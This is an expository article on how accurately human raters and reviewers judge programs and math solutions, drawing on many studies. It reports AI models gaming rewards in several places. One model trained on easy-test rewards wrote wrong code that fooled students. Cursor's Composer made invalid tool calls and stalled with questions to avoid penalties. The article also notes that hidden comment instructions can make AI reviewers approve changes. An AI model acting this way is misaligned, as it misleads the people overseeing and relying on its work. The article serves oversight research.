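CodePrefBench also removes comments from the code by default. When Liu and colleagues restored the comments, two of the models they had trained scored about 4 and 6 points lower on correctness, perhaps because a confidently worded comment makes faulty code look sound. They did not test developers with the comments restored. Programs in ordinary RLHF data usually come with comments and an explanation, which could mislead people too.

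### From single verdicts to comparisons

In many experiments, raters judge one program at a time. Signal detection theory provides a way to estimate how well the same raters would pick the correct program from a pair. It measures a rater's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones separately from their general willingness to accept a program.

The theory assumes that each program makes an impression on the rater, which can be stronger or weaker. Correct programs make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. When judging a single program, the rater accepts it if the impression is above some personal threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formula for the distance between the two groups, called d′ ("d prime"):

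d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of wrong programs accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. A rater who accepts 70% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 1.05.

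In a comparison, the rater needs no threshold and can pick whichever program makes the better impression. The correct program's lead over the wrong one is d′ on average. Both impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the correct program comes out ahead is then

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of the normal curve below a value. For this rater, 1.05 / √2 is about 0.74, and Φ(0.74) is about 77%.

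The earlier coin-toss model, in which the rater guesses when they would accept both programs or reject both, predicts only 70% because it leaves out how convincing each program was. A real rater who would accept both programs may still find one more convincing, and that preference will be right more often than not.

The difference between the models can be large:

| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Pairwise accuracy, coin toss | Pairwise accuracy, signal detection |
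|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 60% | 65% | 77% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| 95% | 45% | 75% | 89% |
| 74% | 51% | 61% | 67% |

The first two raters have almost the same d′, but the second is much more lenient. This leniency doubles false acceptances when programs come one at a time but does not reduce accuracy when they come in pairs. The last row uses the error rates of the 86 programmers who judged assertions in the study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues. If they had seen a correct assertion next to an incorrect one, the formula suggests that they would have picked the correct one about two thirds of the time. Comparisons would have helped them only a little, because leniency caused only some of their errors.

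The formula assumes that a rater's impressions of correct programs and of wrong programs both follow a normal curve, with the same spread. It also assumes that the two impressions in a pair vary independently and that the rater doesn't favor the program shown first or second. Stanislaw and Todorov single out equal spread as especially doubtful, and yes-or-no verdicts can't be used to test it.

Researchers can drop some of these assumptions if raters give graded answers, for example from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct". They can then calculate the share of correct programs and the share of wrong programs that a rater would accept at each threshold, and plot one against the other to get a receiver operating characteristic curve. The psychologist David Green showed in 1964 that the area under this curve equals the expected pairwise accuracy of an unbiased rater, whatever the shape of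 the distributions (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996, *Triangles in ROC space*).

A single pair of error rates gives only one point on that curve, but it still limits the possible area under the curve. The curve starts at zero and is expected to rise less and less steeply. For the rater who accepts 70% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, every such curve has an area between 70% and 87%. The coin-toss model gives the bottom of this range, and the normal curve gives a value near the middle.

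Independence is also doubtful when both programs solve the same task. If an unfamiliar topic makes the rater suspicious of both, the suspicion lowers both impressions equally and cancels out in the comparison. If the impressions have a correlation of r, the √2 in the formula becomes √(2(1 − r)), and a correlation of 0.5 would raise the expected accuracy from 77% to 85%. But a misunderstanding can do more harm in a comparison, because a rater who has misread the task will tend to prefer the program that makes the same mistake.

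People do not always follow the formula. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases* reports a recognition-memory experiment in which both younger and older adults had a higher d′ when choosing between two items than when judging items singly. The two values would have been equal if the formula held exactly. Programs take much longer to read than memory-test items, so a rater with a fixed amount of time might lose some of this advantage by having to study two. The converted figures are best treated as rough estimates.

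### Asking three raters

CodePrefBench used three developers per pair because a majority can correct one person's mistake. If each of three raters picks the correct program with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority of three raters is correct when all three are right or exactly two are. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, these cases have probabilities of 0.343 and 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Using three raters instead of one therefore triples the cost and improves accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

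Shared errors reduce this gain. If the three raters always make the same choice, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one rater. In a more realistic case between these extremes, the raters don't copy one another, but each is right 90% of the time on 60 easy pairs and 40% of the time on 40 misleading ones, which again averages 70%. The majority will then be right on 97.2% of the easy pairs but only 35.2% of the misleading ones, or 72.4% overall, so most of the gain disappears.

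The vote lowers accuracy on the misleading pairs because each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in data from students who classified images of blood cells. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they individually missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes in groups of three, five and seven missed more of them as the group grew. In conditions where individuals were usually right, larger groups made fewer errors.

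The students' bias came partly from knowing that cancerous cells were rare. Raters who mostly see working programs might become lenient in the same way. A comparison with exactly one wrong program removes that reason for leniency, but it doesn't help with a bug that most raters fail to notice.

The developers in CodePrefBench shared some mistakes of this kind. On a task that involved splitting a string at spaces or commas and counting certain lower-case letters, all three developers overlooked the lower-case requirement and so misjudged the pair. On another task, the developers couldn't tell the programs apart because they didn't consider what happens when the input is zero. These examples don't prove that the developers shared errors more often than chance would predict. If each developer was independently wrong 25% of the time, all three would be wrong together on about 10 of the 660 correctness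 pairs.

Liu and colleagues report only the accuracy of the majority vote, but the formula gives a rough range for individual developers. If the developers' mistakes were independent, a majority score of 84.9% would correspond to individual accuracy of about 75%. If they all made the same mistakes, individual accuracy would also be 84.9%. This calculation treats undecided pairs as coin tosses. A dataset with one rater per comparison would probably be less accurate than the published score, by up to ten points.

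### Comparisons since 2025

For a newer experiment, reported in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. The graduates answered 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese high-school mathematics tests, with up to 20 minutes for each. Working alone, they were right 66.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 82.5% when they saw two other participants' solutions before answering. Picking one of those two answers at random would have scored 66.4%, so comparing the reasoning seems to have helped.

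Participants gained less from AI solutions on harder questions, where they scored 43.8% alone. With two solutions from the small model Qwen2.5-7B they scored 53.1%, and with two from the larger Qwen2.5-72B they scored 68.8%. The models scored 46.1% and 63.3%, so participants beat them by only 7.0 and 5.5 points. Each margin is about four of the 64 questions, which could easily be luck. Most of the improvement with the larger model seems to have come from better solutions rather than better judging. This is also not a strict test of pairwise accuracy, since both solutions could be right or both wrong, and participants could give a third answer.

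The large new datasets for code record what people prefer. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected votes from people who could run both programs in a pair and try out the results. Two experts with more than five years' experience later judged 470 of the conversations again, with 10 minutes for each comparison. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. If every pair had one right answer, the experts' disagreements would imply an average error rate of at least 8.4%. But the disagreements came mainly from how each person used and interpreted the running program, so many of these pairs may have had no single right answer.

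The choice was often unclear even when people could run the code. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed 4,731 conversations from the same platform and found that 41% of pairs were so close that it would take more than 300 judgments to establish reliably which side people preferred. The share was 17.6% for Chatbot Arena, where people compare general chatbot answers. The paper attributes the close votes to the many qualities people value in code besides whether it works, such as readability, efficiency and interface quality.

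Correctness still influences these votes. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 language models and found that correctness and obedience to instructions about things other than function together predicted human preference much better than either did alone. A rater may therefore knowingly vote for an incorrect program because it follows the rest of the request more closely.

The wording of the question could affect how often this happens. When Liu and colleagues stopped telling two of their trained models which quality to judge, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the other. Accuracy on correctness rose slightly for one model and fell for the other. They didn't test this change with the developers, but a rater who is asked only which answer is "better" also has to decide which quality to judge.

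## Judging programs before and after a model is trained for approval

How often raters err also depends on which model wrote the programs. OpenAI's contractors and the developers in CodePrefBench judged programs that had already been written. In RLHF the model keeps changing, and the programs it writes late in training may be harder to judge than its early ones. Wen and colleagues tested this by having ten students judge a model's programs from before and after training. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it.

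### A reward made of two easy tests

The researchers first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate reference solutions to problems from APPS, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they simulated the raters.

In a pilot study, the students often checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The researchers modeled the simulated reward on this habit, giving a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

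Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the two simplest tests use the lists 1, 2, 3 and 5, 4. A program that starts with a "largest so far" of zero and works through the list passes both tests and earns the full reward, but it gives the wrong answer for a list that contains only negative numbers.

Wen and colleagues compared the reward, which was based on the two easy tests, with the students' verdicts to check that it resembled human judgment. The correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. The two easy tests also predicted the students' verdicts better than the full test suite did.

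That is decent support for the simulation, but the reward leaves out anything a person might notice by reading the code, so the model was not trained to keep it readable. A reward model fitted to real ratings would probably give some credit for clear structure and sensible names.

### What the students decided

The students were majoring in computer science or electronic engineering and had experience with Python. Some had entered programming competitions. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. They didn't know which version of the model had written it, and no student saw the same problem twice. The sample included one program from each version of the model for each of 250 problems. A program counted as correct if it passed the full APPS test suite.

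After the model was trained for approval, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share of correct programs barely increased. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A developer who relied on their approval would have concluded that the model had become much better at programming.

The two increases also show what kind of mistake the students were making. Each additional wrong program they accept raises both approval and error. Each additional correct program they reject raises error but lowers approval. If x and y are the changes in these two kinds of mistake, as shares of all programs, and the share of correct programs stays the same, then

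x + y = 14.4 (rise in error)

x − y = 14.3 (rise in approval)

This gives x = 14.35 and y = 0.05, so almost all the extra mistakes were false acceptances. A small rise in correctness would change these figures only slightly.

The students had also become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, which signal detection theory describes as a fall in d′. If they had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more programs of every kind and so rejected fewer correct ones, but false rejections did not fall.

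The raters don't seem to have put less effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 on each program from the starting model, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The false acceptance rates come only from problems that both versions of the model failed, so the trained model's mistakes can't have been harder to spot just because they were on different problems.

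### How the wrong programs got past them

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a student tried. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests. The model had never been shown those tests, but it had been rewarded for passing similar ones.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that people write. It may not have needed to, because the students mostly tried easy inputs, and training removed programs that fail on easy inputs.

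The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. In one example, the starting model put the main decision in a short function called "check", where the mistake was easy to find. The trained model's program for the same problem had no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions. The student gave up on following the logic, wrote tests instead, and wrongly accepted the program after it passed all of them. That program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests for the problem, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

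The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. Many students began by searching for code that might fail at the edge of a list. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looks at the two previous customers, which can't work for someone at the front of the queue. According to the paper, this would crash the program, but in Python it would usually read from the end of the list instead, which is still wrong. The trained model's program first checks that there are two previous customers. A student accepted this program after it passed all five tests they tried, but it was also wrong.

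False acceptances may also have risen because the trained model's wrong programs were closer to being right, which would make their faults harder to spot. In the paper's "check" example and one other, the trained model's program passed fewer APPS tests than the starting model's, but in a third example it passed 26.8% of them while the starting model's passed none. The paper doesn't give an average, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from better programs that still failed and how much from faults that were better hidden.

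Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. Despite the name, the reward explains the result without any attempt by the model to persuade. They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The same method had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on this model. They conclude that a detector that works on deliberately planted misbehavior may fail on misbehavior that training produces by accident. The probe may also have failed because the model had no internal sign that a program was wrong.

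### Training on correctness instead

The students might have done worse because reinforcement learning makes a model's code harder to judge, whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model with a reward for passing every APPS test, and had people judge its programs on 160 of the 250 problems.

This version wrote more correct programs, and false acceptance rose much less than with the two-test reward. The students also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The paper graphs these results but does not give the percentages.

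The control is probably the most useful part of the experiment. Both versions were trained with reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem, but false acceptance rose sharply only with the reward that imitated the students' own checks. Wen and colleagues don't say whether the control's programs were easier to read, so the results can't separate the effect of messy code from the effect of passing easy tests. An experiment that rewarded programs for passing two tests and for being readable would help settle this.

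### How much ten students can show

The error rate rose for nine of the ten students. If training had made no difference, and each student's error rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would have risen only about 1% of the time. The researchers' own test, which also accounts for the size of each student's change, gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

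The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. With ten students and a p-value of 0.049, a rise of about 14 points has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to almost 29. The false acceptance figures come from about 100 problems, and the 18.3-point rise has a standard error of about 7 points if the verdicts are independent.

Wen and colleagues also selected the ten students from 20 people they had hired, after each had judged ten programs for practice. They dropped those who had cheated, for example by submitting answers that looked like ChatGPT's, and those who had been very careless. Some had written tests with the wrong input format and rejected the program when it failed. The remaining students were probably more careful than an average new rater, and perhaps less likely to reject a program by mistake. The selection would affect the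 error rates for both versions of the model, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

The payment scheme had an odd effect. Students rated how confident they were that a program was correct, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as accepting it. They earned more for being right, especially if they were certain:

| Student's answer | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
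|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| Fairly confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A student with probability p of being right could expect to earn 1 + 8p dollars for claiming to be certain and 2 + 2p dollars for claiming to be fairly confident. For a student who was guessing, p was 0.5, so answering "certain", "fairly confident" or "unsure" paid $5, $3 or $2 on average. Claiming certainty therefore always had the highest expected pay, even for a guess. Wen and colleagues set the payments this way to discourage "unsure", and they warn that the confidence ratings shouldn't be read as probabilities. The students didn't choose ratings only by expected pay, since most of the additional false acceptances after training were rated "fairly confident".

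The scheme gave students no reason to favor accepting over rejecting, so it shouldn't have distorted the verdicts much. But an "unsure" counted as a rejection, which was the right verdict for a wrong program. Some students who would have said "unsure" may have guessed "correct" instead, and more may have done so if the trained model's programs were more confusing. Raters who are free to say they can't tell might accept fewer wrong programs than these students did.

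The other limits are harder to quantify. The experiment used one small model and short competition problems, and no human ratings were used to train the programming model. The ten-minute limit was also much shorter than the roughly 50 minutes that OpenAI's contractors spent on a review. The students used nearly all of their time, so more might have helped, particularly with code that took longer to read. Wen and colleagues say that raters with more or less skill should be tested too.

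### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wrote the most detailed criticism of it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they posted in December 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code.

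Their main objection is to the paper's other half, on reading comprehension. The training code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. When they gave a newer model the full story and changed the prompts, training made it more accurate instead of more misleading.

Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming half. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which removed the end of roughly 30% to 35% of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the model may have written dense code to avoid running out of space, or complicated code to cover cases the missing text might have mentioned. Either would make its programs harder for students to read, for reasons unrelated to human approval.

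They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the experiment with people, but they tested the published starting model and found that it solved about 35% of the problems, close to the original result. They write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text accounted for most of the effect in programming.

The control gives another reason to think the length limit doesn't explain most of the false acceptances. Wen and colleagues probably trained the control with the same limits, so if cut-off text alone made programs misleading, the control's programs would have been misleading too. Yet false acceptance rose much less for the control, and correctness improved. The criticism is stronger for readability, because the paper doesn't report how readable the control's programs were. The length limit could explain the dense code even if the two-test reward explains most of the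 false acceptances.

In a reply that appeared with the first version of the criticism, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. In the programming half, the reward was meant to imitate raters who have little time to write tests. They stand by the word "unintended" because they never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long text, and that the largest AI companies may be able to afford to avoid this, but many others can't.

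The reply also describes the work as a "model organism", a model that researchers build with a known flaw to study it. The paper had made the stronger claim that the effect emerges from standard and innocuous practices. Chandna and colleagues have a good case that the experiment can't show how often, or how strongly, this happens in commercial training. But it still shows that the same students, working in the same way, can be much worse at judging one model's programs than another's, and whether the training was typical matters less for that finding.

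An error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date afterwards. A company that tested its raters on the starting model's programs would have expected them to accept about 30% of wrong programs, but the true figure for the trained model was closer to 48%. Wen and colleagues point out that spot checks by the developers might not reveal the change, because developers can miss the same faults as the raters.

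### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new raters and a stronger model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some related evidence, though about text rather than code. It compares models before and after RLHF and reports that they became systematically more indifferent to whether their statements were true. The models in this comparison, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, were about as small as the one the students judged.

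Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model partly on how users respond. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. At another point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Both behaviors resulted from gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward. Neither shows that users mistook wrong code for correct code, as the students did.

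The closest recent experiment uses an AI judge instead of human raters. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. One was rewarded for passing tests, the other when a larger model judged its code correct. The two versions differ clearly when their code is run but much less in the judge's verdicts, where the gap almost vanishes by 128 attempts per problem.

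Part of this comes from the experiment counting a problem as solved if the judge approves any one of the model's attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong programs, independently each time. A model that writes only wrong programs would get at least one approved on 81% of problems with 32 attempts (1 − 0.95³²), and on more than 99% with 128. With enough attempts, even a fairly accurate judge would be unable to tell such a model from a good one. The same arithmetic would apply to a human rater if a developer kept generating programs until the rater approved one.

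## Professional code reviewers and known defects

Contractors and students gave most of the verdicts discussed so far, so their errors might reflect a lack of skill or motivation. Working developers review each other's code as part of their jobs, and experiments since the 1970s have tested how well they do it. These professionals also missed many defects, often about half, and they missed many more when they weren't looking for that kind of defect.

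### Reading and testing code at NASA

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1987, tested 32 professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. They wrote ground software for satellites and had an average of ten years' experience. Each examined three programs of 147 to 365 lines, using a different method for each:

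- Code reading: the programmer works out from the source code what each part does and compares this with the specification, without running anything.
- Functional testing: the programmer chooses inputs from the specification and runs the program without seeing its code.
- Structural testing: the programmer chooses inputs that make every statement run, then checks the outputs against the specification.

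The programs contained 28 faults. At least 19 were mistakes made by the original programmers, so the results don't depend only on planted bugs. Some of the faults were easy to overlook. One program filled its empty input buffer with the letter "z", so it ignored any line of input that began with a z.

The professionals spent an average of 2¾ hours on each program and found 50% of the faults. The differences Basili and Selby report between methods imply detection rates of about 60% for code reading, 50% for functional testing and 39% for structural testing. The professionals had expected functional testing, the method they used most, to work best. Code reading did not beat functional testing in either of two student groups that did the same exercise, so its advantage may depend on experience.

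A tester has to choose an input that triggers the fault, and then notice that the output is wrong. The professionals chose inputs that exposed 62% of the faults, but reported only 70% of those. The other 30% produced wrong output that the tester accepted or never looked at properly. So letting raters run a program, as OpenAI did in its planted-bug study, doesn't ensure that they will notice when it fails.

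The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults. Code readers' estimates matched their actual results fairly well (a correlation of 0.79), while functional testers' estimates had no relation to their results. Across all 74 professionals and students, years of professional work correlated only weakly with the number of faults found (0.22).

### Telling reviewers what to look for

An average catch rate can hide large differences between defects. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years. The participants reviewed about 140 lines of Java at their own pace, without knowing the study was about security.

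Eighty of the reviewers saw code that was open to SQL injection because it put an employee's ID straight into a database query, so an attacker could enter an "ID" that rewrote the query. The other 66 saw code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting unchecked input and have much the same remedy, but 65% of the first group found the SQL injection, a textbook example, while only 21% of the second group found the unchecked number. Reviewers seem to have recognized a familiar pattern more often than they worked out how a user could exploit the code.

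The researchers then warned the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 out of 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 out of 52 found the unchecked number. Eight people mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

This second attempt gave reviewers both extra time and a warning, and either could have helped. *Less is More* (2022), a similar experiment from the following year, avoids this problem by giving separate groups different instructions from the start. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering users, again online and at their own pace. The code had two security flaws. It could write a user's unencrypted password to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers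 can break quickly.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its counts, 28 out of 41, give 68%.)

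A sentence or two of security instructions tripled the share of reviewers who found at least one vulnerability, from 24% to 72%, which is a very large effect for such brief instructions. The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The checklists made no clear difference, even though the shorter one listed only items relevant to this code. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But many reviewers who overlooked the weak algorithm said they lacked the knowledge, and one had considered MD5 a good choice. Even when instructions direct reviewers to the right line, the reviewers still have to know what is wrong with it.

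A rater asked only which of two programs is better is probably in much the same position as the 33 reviewers who were told nothing about security. Naming security in the instructions should help, though it might also distract raters from other bugs or lead to false alarms. Neither experiment measured these side effects. The reviewers may also have been unusually willing, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the second experiment left before the end.

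### Starting from an AI-written review

A list of specific problems might affect reviewers even more than a sentence of instructions does. Tufano and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who wrote 72 reviews of 12 programs, each between 75 and 528 lines long. The researchers had added 48 issues to the programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Roughly a fifth to a third were functional defects, such as a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

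The developers had no fixed time limit. They wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and another third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they received a supposedly automatic review that in fact listed every issue the researchers had added.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
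| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 review did not raise the catch rate. Developers who had GPT-4's comments tended to stay close to them when adding their own, while those who worked alone commented on a wide range of lines. The extra issues reported by developers with the GPT-4 review were mostly minor.

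On average, the GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of the added issues. A developer who kept those and found half of the others would have reached about 71%, but the actual figure was 50%. The developers may have largely stopped searching once they had a list, or the issues GPT-4 missed may also be hard for people to find. The narrower spread of comments supports the first explanation, but both could be true.

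The result is also less certain than the two identical medians suggest. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of the GPT-4 review is almost exactly zero, but for a developer who would find half the issues alone, the 95% interval for the share found with the review runs from about a third to two thirds. The review could therefore still help or hurt moderately. Today's AI reviewers would also list more of the issues than GPT-4 did.

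When the developers received the complete review, they kept nearly all of it, but they saved no time because they had to check the comments. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers an AI review only after they have finished their own, so that they don't limit their search to the issues the model flagged. That order would also help keep raters' errors independent when several of them judge the same item.

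Simpler cues can also influence which bugs reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, existing comments helped some of the 85 participants find types of bug they would otherwise have missed. Such cues aren't always harmful, because their effect depends on whether they direct reviewers to where the bugs are.

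### When reviewers think a model wrote the code

Developers increasingly review code that a model wrote, and knowing this may affect how they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label, not the code.

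Participants looked longer at the labeled passages. On one complex 25-line passage, they spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60% more time. Several participants had said they read the labeled passages more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across the code in steps of the same length, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they did not.

The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure whether anyone found them, so the experiment provides no catch rate and no evidence on whether the extra time helped. Participants who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. The first group would presumably miss more of any logical errors in AI-written code.

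Kaufman, Murali and colleagues measured how well programmers detect faults in AI-written code. Their programmers rejected 49% of incorrect assertions, which is close to the catch rates for human-written code in the NASA and GPT-4 experiments. This does not show that AI-written faults are equally hard to find, because the tasks are too different and a programmer who guessed on every assertion would also have rejected about half of the incorrect ones.

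Larger changes in real projects are harder to study. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the evidence on how AI affects review quality and speed as mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about AI-written changes and calls for controlled experiments on whether reviewers trust these changes too readily. Its results are based on what reviewers say they do, which the eye-tracking study suggests can differ from what they do.

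### Should AI agents replace human reviewers?

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives reasons to expect such misplaced trust. Programmers who change unfamiliar code have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, and may not realize this, because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism. AI-written code makes the problem worse because it looks plausible even when it is wrong. Spinellis concludes that reviewers should be more vigilant, but offers no measurements.

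Monperrus (2026) makes a similar diagnosis in *The End of Code Review* but draws the opposite conclusion, that AI agents should take over routine review. He argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right, the tests pass and a careful reading would take too long. Agents also produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers either delay the work or rush. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

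Monperrus bases this on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. The catch rates in this section support his view that human review is unreliable, but a review that finds half the bugs is still useful. Its value after an agent's review depends on how many of the remaining bugs a person would find. If an agent misses 30% of the bugs in a change and a person finds half of those, 15% of the original bugs remain. If the person finds only bugs that the agent has already caught, the human review adds nothing to the catch rate.

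The same reasoning applies when one model checks another's work. Monperrus acknowledges that if both models come from the same family, the reviewing model may overlook the kind of flaw that the writing model tends to produce. He proposes specialized reviewing models for security. To reduce missed defects in general, he proposes several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, which must all agree before a change goes ahead. As with a panel of human raters, adding agents helps much less if they all miss the same bugs.

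The agents may well not be independent. Monperrus co-wrote the 2026 repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which AI-written programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Agents might share fewer errors when reviewing code than when writing it, but a company would need to measure this before relying on it. Agents can also be manipulated in a way that people can't. As Monperrus notes, somebody could hide instructions in a comment that tell the agent to approve the change, and no complete defense exists.

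In the 2026 benchmark from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, the best AI reviewer caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but its five comments omitted about a fifth of the bugs that humans had spotted. Human reviewers also consider things that bug counts don't include, and maintainers sometimes reject patches that pass every test. A project that dropped human review would save time but miss some of the bugs that people catch, and how many missed bugs would be acceptable would depend on what the software does.

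## Checking school mathematics under time limits and with AI critiques

Reviewers sometimes miss a defect in code because they don't know enough about the library or the kind of attack involved. Grade-school mathematics mostly avoids that problem because nearly any adult can follow each step. It also comes with an answer key. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI contractors to judge a model's solutions to such problems, and found that training the model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge.

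### Forty-five seconds per solution

In a typical problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, and the task is to find the father's age. Contractors saw a problem like this with a model's worked solution and had 45 seconds to mark the solution true or false. They couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if they ran out of time.

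In the main experiment, 75 contractors gave 15,983 verdicts. Each worked for at most four hours in total, to limit learning and fatigue. They saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers dropped the results of four contractors whose performance they couldn't distinguish from guessing. A company without an answer key would have had trouble spotting those four, so ordinary rating data probably includes verdicts from people like them.

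The time limit was deliberately tight. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 180 words in 45 seconds, but one task in the paper, about the combined weight of five animals, is well over 200 words long.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when its final answer matched the key. The model learned to solve many more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. Contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

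The paper shows the contractors' accuracy in graphs without printing the percentages. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. The accuracy scale on the paper's main graph runs from 65% to 85%, so the error rate probably rose from below 20% to around 30%.

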